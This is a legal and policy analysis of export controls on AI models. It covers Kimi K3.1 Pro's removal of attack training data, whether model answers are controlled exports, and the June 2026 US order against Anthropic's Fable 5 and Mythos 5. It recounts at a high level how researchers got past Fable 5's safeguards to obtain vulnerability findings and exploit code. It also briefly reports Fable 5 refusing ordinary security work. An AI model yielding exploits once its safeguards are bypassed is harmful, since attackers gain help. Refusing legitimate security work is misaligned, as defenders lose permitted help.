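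### Removing attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, as Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

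The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, probably because much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill.

Still, this method has an advantage over training a model to refuse. Removing a model's refusals restores access to abilities it already had, whereas adding missing knowledge takes suitable material and further training. A capable group could do that, but a casual user might not bother.

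Removing training material, however, makes the model less helpful to everyone, including a company that wants to test its own network. A classifier can allow that company's request and block a stranger who tries to break in, at least when it judges correctly. Moonshot's effort would also make little difference under the size thresholds in 4E091 and in China's draft, because removing some of the training text hardly changes the number of parameters or training operations.

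### Chokepoints after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, which are stages in a supply chain that are hard to go around. The measures that governments have adopted or threatened show roughly how far such controls can go.

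No one can hold back a model's weights after they are published, so a government could require a licence to publish them. China's draft includes a lenient version of this requirement. An essay in Just Security argues that strict export controls on open models would force developers to check users' identities, which would end open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. The second objection is strong for cyberattacks, because an American can download an American model and attack an American company without exporting anything.

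Chips are harder to copy than weights, so controls on chips have more effect, but mainly on training and on services with many users. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. About thirty H100 chips could hold it, with some memory left to run it. The November rule's threshold is roughly 25 times higher, and it applies only to certain foreign companies. Controls on chipmaking machines take effect even earlier. According to another essay in Just Security, these still impose real costs and delays, but export controls probably cannot decide who leads in AI while open models spread. Khawam's argument therefore holds up reasonably well for models that nobody has trained yet, but chip controls do little against a criminal group that already has the weights of Kimi K3 and can rent thirty chips.

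The American government has also threatened companies that make open models. In July its officials accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding Moonshot to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Such measures could make Moonshot's next model slower and more expensive to build. But Dean Ball of OpenAI, which would gain from weaker competition, doubted that distillation explained the quality of Moonshot's Kimi K3. If Ball is right, cutting off Moonshot's access to American models' answers would hold it back less than officials hope.

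The remaining option is to apply controls to hosting companies. An essay in Lawfare describes pressure to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and a letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations oppose broad restrictions. Liability could lead hosts to check their customers and filter answers, which would restore some of the control lost when the weights were published. If the liability were so heavy that hosts dropped the models, the most determined users would run them on their own machines without a classifier.

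## Can an AI model's answer be a controlled export? The Law Reform Institute's tests

American export law may already cover a model's answer if the answer contains technical information that the law restricts, even though controls on model weights do not cover answers. The Law Reform Institute, an American legal policy group where Khawam works, tested whether leading models produce such information. It described the results in *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a Just Security essay that was online by December 2025.

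The tests concerned weapons, which fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), administered by the State Department. The ITAR cover the "defense articles" on the US Munitions List and "technical data" about them. They are stricter than the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers for dual-use items, including the listed cyber tools.

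The Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories on the Munitions List, without using jailbreaks. It had the answers assessed by an expert who had previously analysed whether particular items fell under the ITAR for the State Department. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

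The Institute calls this a proof of concept. It did not measure how often the models gave such answers, and nobody built anything from them to check their accuracy. Accuracy matters legally because the ITAR cover information "required" to make or use a defence article, and a drawing with the wrong dimensions may not qualify. The Institute has sensibly kept the categories secret to avoid giving anyone a guide to evading the rules. As a result, outsiders cannot check whether a library already held the same information, which would take it outside the ITAR. On the other hand, someone willing to use jailbreaks would probably have got more out of the same models.

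### Information without an author

The legal argument starts with two definitions. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a Pentagon agency's copy of the EAR text, defines "technology" as information, in any form from a blueprint to a spoken remark, that is necessary for activities such as developing, producing or using an item. The ITAR definition, in eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*, covers, among other things, information required to design, manufacture, operate or repair defence articles. It excludes general scientific and engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach.

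Neither definition mentions who or what produced the information, so the Institute concludes that a detailed schematic of a missile guidance system has the same legal status whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it. This is the strongest part of the argument, because if machine-written text were exempt, anyone could escape the controls on a blueprint by asking a model to rewrite it.

The information also has to be exported. The EAR definition of an export, reproduced in Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, covers any transmission out of the United States. It also covers deemed exports, which are releases of the information to a foreign person inside the country. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release to include "oral or written exchanges". So an answer containing controlled technology seems to be an ordinary export if the user is in Munich and a deemed export if the user is a German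 visiting Chicago.

Whether access to the model is itself an export is a separate question. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay in the Harvard Law Review, points out that someone who uses a hosted model never sees its weights or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) adds that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online. In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would change that.

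Rozenshtein says the EAR definition of technology "arguably" covers a model's answers, including those that would help with cyberattacks. A Harvard Law Review piece accepts that each answer would be a release to the user, but notes that answers the model has not yet given offer at most potential access. On this reading, a regulator has a stronger case against a particular answer than against the whole service, but only after the user has received that answer.

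### Who the exporter is

When Boeing ships aircraft parts to a foreign buyer, Boeing is the exporter. BIS defines an exporter as the person in the United States with the authority "to determine and control the sending of items" abroad. The ITAR do not define the term, but their rules imply much the same meaning.

If a user in China asks an American model for controlled information, the user is the recipient and so can't be the exporter. The Institute thinks the most defensible choice of exporter is the company that developed the model and gave the user access. That company chooses the safeguards, screens the users and can withdraw the service, even if it can't fully control any one answer.

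The developer might reply that it never decided to send this answer and did not know what it contained, as a telephone company would if an engineer read out a blueprint over the phone. The comparison doesn't help the developer much, because its own system produces the answer, while a telephone company only carries what its customers supply.

The Institute limits its conclusion to closed models that one company both develops and runs. Many people use models through another company's product, and the company that knows the customer may not control the model. With open-weight models, the developer may have no connection with the user. If an American asks for the information and emails it abroad, the American is the exporter of that email, as with the researcher in Chicago and her exploit.

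If the developer is the exporter, its civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government does not have to prove that it intended the violation or was careless. The developer could still be liable if a user jailbroke the model. Criminal penalties are harder to impose because they require a wilful violation.

### When an answer is already public

Both sets of rules exempt public information. Models learn largely from public text, so these exemptions probably cover most of what they produce.

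The EAR exemption for published information is broader than the ITAR one. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, technology is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough. The ITAR definition of "public domain", reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34*, lists specific channels, such as bookshops, libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States and university research. Other kinds of public release count only if the government has approved them. A model that repeats a page from a hobbyist's website may therefore be repeating material that is published under the EAR but still controlled under the ITAR.

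A model can also combine or extend public facts to produce something that no single source contains. The Institute argues that such an answer may be new controlled information even if all the training data was public. It offers no test for when a combination becomes new. A summary of three public papers seems unlikely to qualify, but a complete design that none of them contains might.

Finally, the Institute argues that a model's answer is not published when it is given, because it goes to one user, even if anyone can use the model. This is right, but it matters only if the information was not already public, since repeating published information in private does not make it unpublished. Under the EAR, the user can also usually make an answer public by posting it.

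BIS has excluded some firearm files from the exemption. Files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun remain under the EAR even when someone posts them online. A machine can also use a working exploit directly, but the section has no similar exception for exploits.

### From missile parts to exploits

The Institute tested defence data, so its results do not show that models produce anything on the cyber list. They likely do, since GPT-6.2 Astra built its own tools to break into AISI's simulated network, and a model that can do that can presumably explain how to write such tools. Testers can check an exploit far more easily than a missile part, by running it on a test machine.

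The argument about definitions and exporters also applies to cybersecurity. If a user in Shanghai asks an American model for an exploit for the Chinese messaging app, a single answer could contain an exploit that needs no licence and an explanation that may need one, because models usually explain the code they write.

The exemption for published information doesn't help if the flaw is a zero-day, because publishing the method would presumably have alerted the people who could fix the flaw.

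Developers face less legal risk from cyber answers than from answers about weapons. The ITAR, which cover weapons, require authorisation for virtually any export of technical data to a foreign person (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025, *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*). For listed cyber technology, License Exception ACE removes the need to apply for a licence in most cases, so the risk lies mainly in answers the exception doesn't cover, such as most answers to users in China or Russia.

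### Why a model cannot classify its own answers

A developer could in principle check each answer before sending it and hold back those that need a licence, but it would have to know who was asking. In the Institute's example, the same information may need no licence when it goes to a Canadian in Canada, might count as a deemed export if a South African receives it in the United States, and might be prohibited entirely if it goes to a Russian in Russia.

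Hosted services mostly do not have these facts. The R Street Institute, a think tank, notes that these services don't ask users' nationality at registration, and that users can easily disguise their location with a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country. Asking for nationality would help with honest users, but the people the rules target would lie. For cyber technology, the system would also need to determine whether the user worked for a government and whether the user was responsible for fixing the flaw.

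The system would then have to classify the answer. An expert can spend hours comparing technical details with the wording of an entry, and may still ask the agency for a ruling. Even when the classification is clear, the system would still have to decide whether the information is already public. A search can confirm that it is, but can also miss public sources, particularly old conference papers and books in university libraries.

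A fairly good filter would not solve the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a service gives 100 million answers a day and 1,000 of them contain controlled information that needs a licence. A filter that catches 95% of those still lets 50 through each day, and under strict liability each could be a violation. If the filter also wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless answers, it blocks about a million a day.

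### The trilemma and the proposed remedy

The Institute describes the developers' position as a trilemma. They cannot reliably classify answers as their models produce them. They cannot block every subject the rules cover, because the rules span many fields, including aerospace, advanced manufacturing and computing, and blocking them all would make the models useless for much legitimate work. And they cannot release models without controls, because they may be legally responsible for the output.

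In practice, developers compromise between these options by blocking some dangerous subjects and accepting some errors. The trilemma therefore mainly describes what companies can do without legal risk. The Institute cites no case in which an agency penalised a developer over a model's answer, so the size of that risk is hard to judge. But a company's lawyers can't rely on officials continuing to overlook violations, especially if the company falls out with the government.

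The Institute proposes that agencies demand strict controls for the most sensitive technologies and allow more flexibility for ordinary dual-use information. Agencies would also give developers incentives to build good safeguards and work with the government, without requiring them to block every controlled answer, which no filter can do. In cybersecurity, this might mean strict duties for a complete attack platform and looser ones for an explanation of a flaw that already has a patch.

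The Institute also wants agencies to consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get something comparable from outside the United States. If a Chinese model gives the same answer, blocking an American one drives away its developer's customers and protects nobody. The EAR already have a procedure for this, which requires that the item actually be available from a non-US source, in comparable quality and in enough quantity to make the control ineffective. But the procedure assesses one item at a time, and its drafters did not have in mind foreign models that can produce new information across many categories.

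Open-weight models easily pass the test of quantity because anyone can copy the file. Quality is harder to judge, since a model may match its American rivals at finding flaws in websites but lag behind them at breaking into a hardened network. Developers' advertising is not much help. According to Lawfare, the Japanese company Sakana promotes its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", but this sales pitch is not evidence of what the model can do.

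An article in Tech Policy Press argues for acting before the evidence is complete. A government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model offers something new may mean acting too late. This argument gives little reason to control answers that foreign models already give. It is stronger for answers that only the leading American models can give, but open models trail those by only a few months, so a control would delay their spread only briefly. The delay would do little for cybersecurity unless defenders used it to patch their systems.

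### Code, answers and free speech

An answer might meet every condition for a controlled export and still be protected by the First Amendment. The amendment restricts the government's power to stop people from speaking, and American courts have applied it to software.

In the best-known case, from the Crypto Wars, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project, along with a paper about it. The government classed encryption software as a munition, so he needed a licence. A district court agreed with him that this was a prior restraint, a government restriction imposed on speech before it takes place. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also sided with Bernstein over source code, which programmers read and discuss, but did not extend the protection to object code, the version that a machine runs. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark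 and Scher, 2025) notes that this ruling does not bind later courts and that the Supreme Court never considered the question.

A year later, in *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they assess the government's interest in regulating it. Researchers can learn about a flaw from a proof-of-concept exploit, but someone can also use it to break into a computer, and a court would weigh both.

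The export rules fit these cases badly because they restrict the forms with the stronger claim to protection as speech. The cyber list covers plain-English explanations but not exploits, and the deemed export rule covers source code but exempts object code. The exemption for published information, which Harvard Law Review describes as an expression of First Amendment values, considerably reduces the conflict with free speech, but not for private conversations.

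A model's answer also raises the question of whose speech it is. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model, much as they protect what people produce with other tools, but not to treat the model as a speaker with its own rights. Other scholars, such as Peter Salib in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, dispute that such text is protected. One difficulty is that the user may not have known what the answer would contain. For example, someone who asks a model to find an unknown flaw in a program is hardly expressing the flaw it finds.

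The user may have a better claim as a listener. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh notes that the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, even though its authors had no First Amendment rights. A student in Ohio could make the same argument for a right to receive a model's explanation of an exploit, but a user in Shanghai probably could not, being outside American jurisdiction. Since the developer can't reliably tell the two apart, a rule meant to block answers to the user in Shanghai would also block answers to the student in Ohio.

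How strictly a court would judge such a rule depends on its form. Courts presume that a direct government ban on publication is unconstitutional, and officials have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety to justify one. Mark and Scher think courts would be more lenient towards a system that licensed the release of models or access to them, provided it had proper procedures. They regard such licensing as sound policy, which may make them optimistic about its chances. Licensing individual answers would be harder to defend than licensing models, because officials would have to judge the content of particular communications. These limits do not apply when a developer refuses a request under its own policy, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

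### Guidance from Commerce and State

The lack of guidance also affects the tests developers use to find out what their models can do. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this problem in biology, where many of the best testers are foreign nationals. If a model gives a dangerous answer during a test in San Francisco, showing it to a British colleague may be a deemed export. Permission can take a month or more, but companies want to finish testing within weeks. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general authorisations to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without separate licences.

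Bloomfield and colleagues want the agencies to explain how such tests can comply and to create narrow exemptions for approved organisations. They also think the threat of liability has some use, because a company that may be responsible for controlled answers has more reason to check whether its model gives them. For employees who use unreleased models, the Institute recommends measures such as logging and staff screening, which are part of the plans universities and defence contractors already use for controlled technology. Cyber testing is somewhat easier, because ACE generally allows an American company to share listed cyber technology with a body such as AISI, which belongs to an allied government outside the restricted country groups.

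When the Institute's essay appeared, neither the Commerce Department nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on models' answers, and neither appears to have done so since. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule left the underlying export control powers in place, so the issue remains. The June 2026 order against Anthropic didn't settle it either, since according to Harvard Law Review the order applied to the models themselves and did not mention individual answers. That month, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called on Commerce to explain publicly what threat it saw and whether other companies' models might face similar restrictions. It also warned that private orders to single companies might be Commerce's only tool unless the government was willing to consider broader safety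 rules.

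## The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government had restricted exports of AI chips for years, but it had never enforced an export control on the use of a model. By most accounts officials were worried about a handful of outputs, mainly descriptions of software flaws, that researchers had obtained by getting past Fable 5's safeguards. The order covered every use of both models, including those unrelated to security, such as drafting contracts.

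### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that block many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted organisations that do defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the release without finding a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic had said at the launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

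Within days, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

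Officials called Anthropic on Friday 12 June, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main passage, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

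The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and the term also covers companies incorporated abroad. The order therefore applied to a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's offices as well as to a customer in Shanghai. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so that evening it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

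### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The next day David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's side in a post on X, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had imposed the control "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

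A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The same report said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials offered no details in their first call and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said that Anthropic's leaders were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. Both sides may be describing the same conversations, because a company that asks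 for evidence before withdrawing its main product can easily seem to be refusing, especially to an official who believes there are only 90 minutes to act.

Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Semafor's later story *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that the government thought some of Anthropic's partners were too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. Suspected Chinese access would help explain why the order included Mythos 5, since Amazon's report was about Fable 5.

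Politics made the government's motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection, but Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities.

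### What weaker models could do

Anthropic had one argument that others could check, based on testing other models. It gave them the tasks in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also tried the single exploit demonstration on eight models, and all of them reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model not generally considered a cyber weapon.

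Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but independent specialists reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised on the Wassenaar controls, read a copy of the research that Anthropic gave her. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she said that the code under review was open source with known flaws, and that Fable 5 had produced scripts to test whether patches worked. She did not think this counted as a bypass, because defenders need a model to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix.

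Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that people familiar with Amazon's concerns described them in similar terms, saying the company was worried about Fable 5 writing proofs of concept. Security teams write these routinely, as the researcher in Chicago did for the messaging app.

The comparison is limited, though, because the flaws were already known. A weaker model might have learned about them in training or found them unusually easy, so the result is weak evidence of whether Fable 5, with its safeguards bypassed, could have found new flaws that the other models would miss. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that nobody could hand Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon had not claimed otherwise. Only Mythos 5 and its predecessor,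 Mythos Preview, could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks.

The government did not publish a test of its own, so the public evidence comes mostly from Anthropic and people who agreed with it. On that evidence, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost no additional help. Sacks's description would be accurate only if the jailbreak could also produce something much worse, and nobody has shown publicly that it could.

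Stamos also led an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. The signatories, more than 100 by SC Media's count, wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that professionals had been joking since launch day about how often Fable 5 refused ordinary security work. Newsday reported that they also thought the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, since defenders would obey it while attackers would use something else.

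Many of the signatories use these models for a living, so they had a stake in the outcome. They wrote that AI had been generating working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year". That counts against restricting only Anthropic's models, but an official might also take it as a reason to restrict more models.

### The two authorities in the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without public rulemaking. As Just Security notes, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. This letter was the first to apply to every foreigner in the world.

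He cited two legal provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It covers any item subject to the regulations, even one not on the control list. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

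The first provision fits one part of the concern, that foreign military intelligence might use the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give this fear some factual basis. But the provision covers particular countries and users, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it to require licences for every foreign person, which would include, for example, a Canadian paralegal with no connection to military intelligence.

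The second provision has no such list of countries, but the act requires consultation between agencies and public notice before officials identify an emerging technology. In a letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had taken those steps and, if not, on what basis it could skip them.

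Both provisions also require an item to control. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. To count as "technology", a model would have to be necessary for some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. The regulations' definition does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, so it was not written with chatbots in mind.

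### Weights, outputs and access

Three days after the order, before the letter became public, Rozenshtein distinguished three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the models' weights, the dangerous outputs the models can produce, and any access to the running models.

A control on model weights would have been the easiest to defend, but it would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees and would not have affected its customers. Rozenshtein observes that this could have shut out some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

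The letter went much further by covering access to the models. Lutnick treated letting a foreign person use them as an export, or as a "release" of technology if the person was in the United States. The Harvard Law Review essay's main objection is that users never see the technology inside the model, and the bureau wrote in 2016 that even "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Mayer Brown also cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the bureau's website when the order went out.

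Commerce could reply that access eventually gives away the technology through distillation. If a laboratory in China can build a similar model using enough of Fable 5's answers, it gains much of what it would have gained from the weights. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extracted abilities from its models this way, so it would find it hard to deny the danger.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing model access to the object code of ordinary software. The deemed export rule exempts object code, even though a programmer can slowly work backwards from it to something like the source code. The essay argues that if the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make giving access to a model a release.

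This is a good answer for foreigners inside the United States but a less complete one for those abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. Commerce would then have to argue that something was sent, and only the answers leave the country. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, so it is a reason to limit bulk use by suspicious accounts, but it does not explain why one person in Toronto should need a licence to ask one question.

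Basing the order on outputs would have given Commerce a better legal theory, because each answer reaches the user and some answers could count as controlled technology. Mayer Brown mentions a narrower reading of the order, in which the bureau was trying to address the models' "offensive output capabilities". That is probably close to what officials had in mind. But Lutnick named two models and did not refer to any kind of answer. A ban on access also stops answers the models have not yet given, which are only potential access.

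An order about outputs would probably not have covered most of what Fable 5 produced in Amazon's findings, because the cyber entries require no licence for the discovery of a vulnerability or for a bare exploit. Section 744.22 could have filled this gap because it extends to unlisted items. Commerce could have used it to require a licence for unpublished exploit code going to Chinese or Russian military intelligence, which is much closer to the provision's purpose. Anthropic would then have had to identify the intelligence officers among its users, which would be difficult because they presumably do not disclose their employer when they sign up.

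The Treasury's sanctions powers would not have solved the problem either. They already cover some cloud services supplied to Russia, so here they suit controls on access to a model better than export law does. But the statute that grants them, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, protects "informational materials", which may include a model and its answers. The Treasury also has no equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

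### Mythos 5 returns before Fable 5

Technical staff from Anthropic met officials on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the more than 100 American companies and government agencies named in an annex, or to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could use the model too. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach the wrong people.

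Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if the aim is to control who has access, because officials could read through a list of 100 organisations but not a list of Fable 5's users. It would be a strange way to control outputs, because Mythos 5 gives more help with attacks than Fable 5 does. Foreign governments and companies did not know when they would regain either model, and European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington.

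On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, lists Anthropic's commitments in Lutnick's final letter: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

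He set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no hearing or appeal. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Anthropic's customers had no part in the truce, although the order had disrupted their businesses too.

### Questions in Congress

The four House members had sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. They asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one developer, and whether Commerce had tested all models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard. Those were the most important questions for a control on outputs. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks some restrictions on exporting frontier models may be justified, called for clear rules and consistent standards.

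Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered some of this at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. The order "wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He conceded that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said that an "is informed" letter did not require them to.

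When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, Kessler said that this work belonged elsewhere in Commerce and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the new classifier and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong but the remaining risk was still too high. Outsiders can't tell without a published assessment.

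Kessler's testimony also gave developers reason not to treat the voluntary framework in President Trump's 2 June executive order on AI as entirely voluntary. Under the framework, developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release, and the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. But when Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the framework.

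On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It did so at the government's request, without waiting for a letter like the one Anthropic received. No second order of that kind appears to have become public since, but such letters are confidential, and the first became known because Anthropic announced it.

### The Legion LegalTech case and the Remote Access Security Act

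Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. Legion had a contract to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to the complaint quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The company told the court that losing the model threatened its survival.

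Legion argued that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest", including the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February, and Rasser says the doctrine was central to that decision. The argument is harder to make against export controls, because courts usually give the executive more room on national security. Still, the government would have to read a rule about military intelligence very broadly to find in it a power to withdraw any hosted model from the world market.

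No court is reported to have ruled on these points. Lutnick lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which gave the company most of what it was asking for and probably made the case moot. Courts sometimes continue with a case when the government could easily repeat what it did, and Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the control, which would have helped Legion argue for continuing. Without a ruling, Commerce can use the same legal theory again.

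Congress could settle part of the dispute by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 act to let the bureau regulate remote access to items under its jurisdiction. The House passed the bill in January, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

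The bill would make an order like the one of 12 June much easier to defend. It would not specify which models Commerce should treat as dangerous or which users should need a licence, so such an order would still ban every answer to stop a few risky ones.

The November rule on chips, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), restricts one kind of remote access without the bill. It requires a licence for the physical chips, so it mostly avoids the question of whether using a computer remotely is an export. But nothing physical is shipped when a customer abroad uses Fable 5 on an American server.

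### A ban on every answer

The order affected far more than the outputs that prompted it. Legion lost a drafting tool, and companies that were using Mythos 5 to find their own flaws lost a security tool. The order did not stop the outputs, because anyone could get the same vulnerabilities and exploit demonstration from GPT-5.5 or download Kimi K2.7. Its terms allowed even an American criminal to keep using Fable 5, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners.

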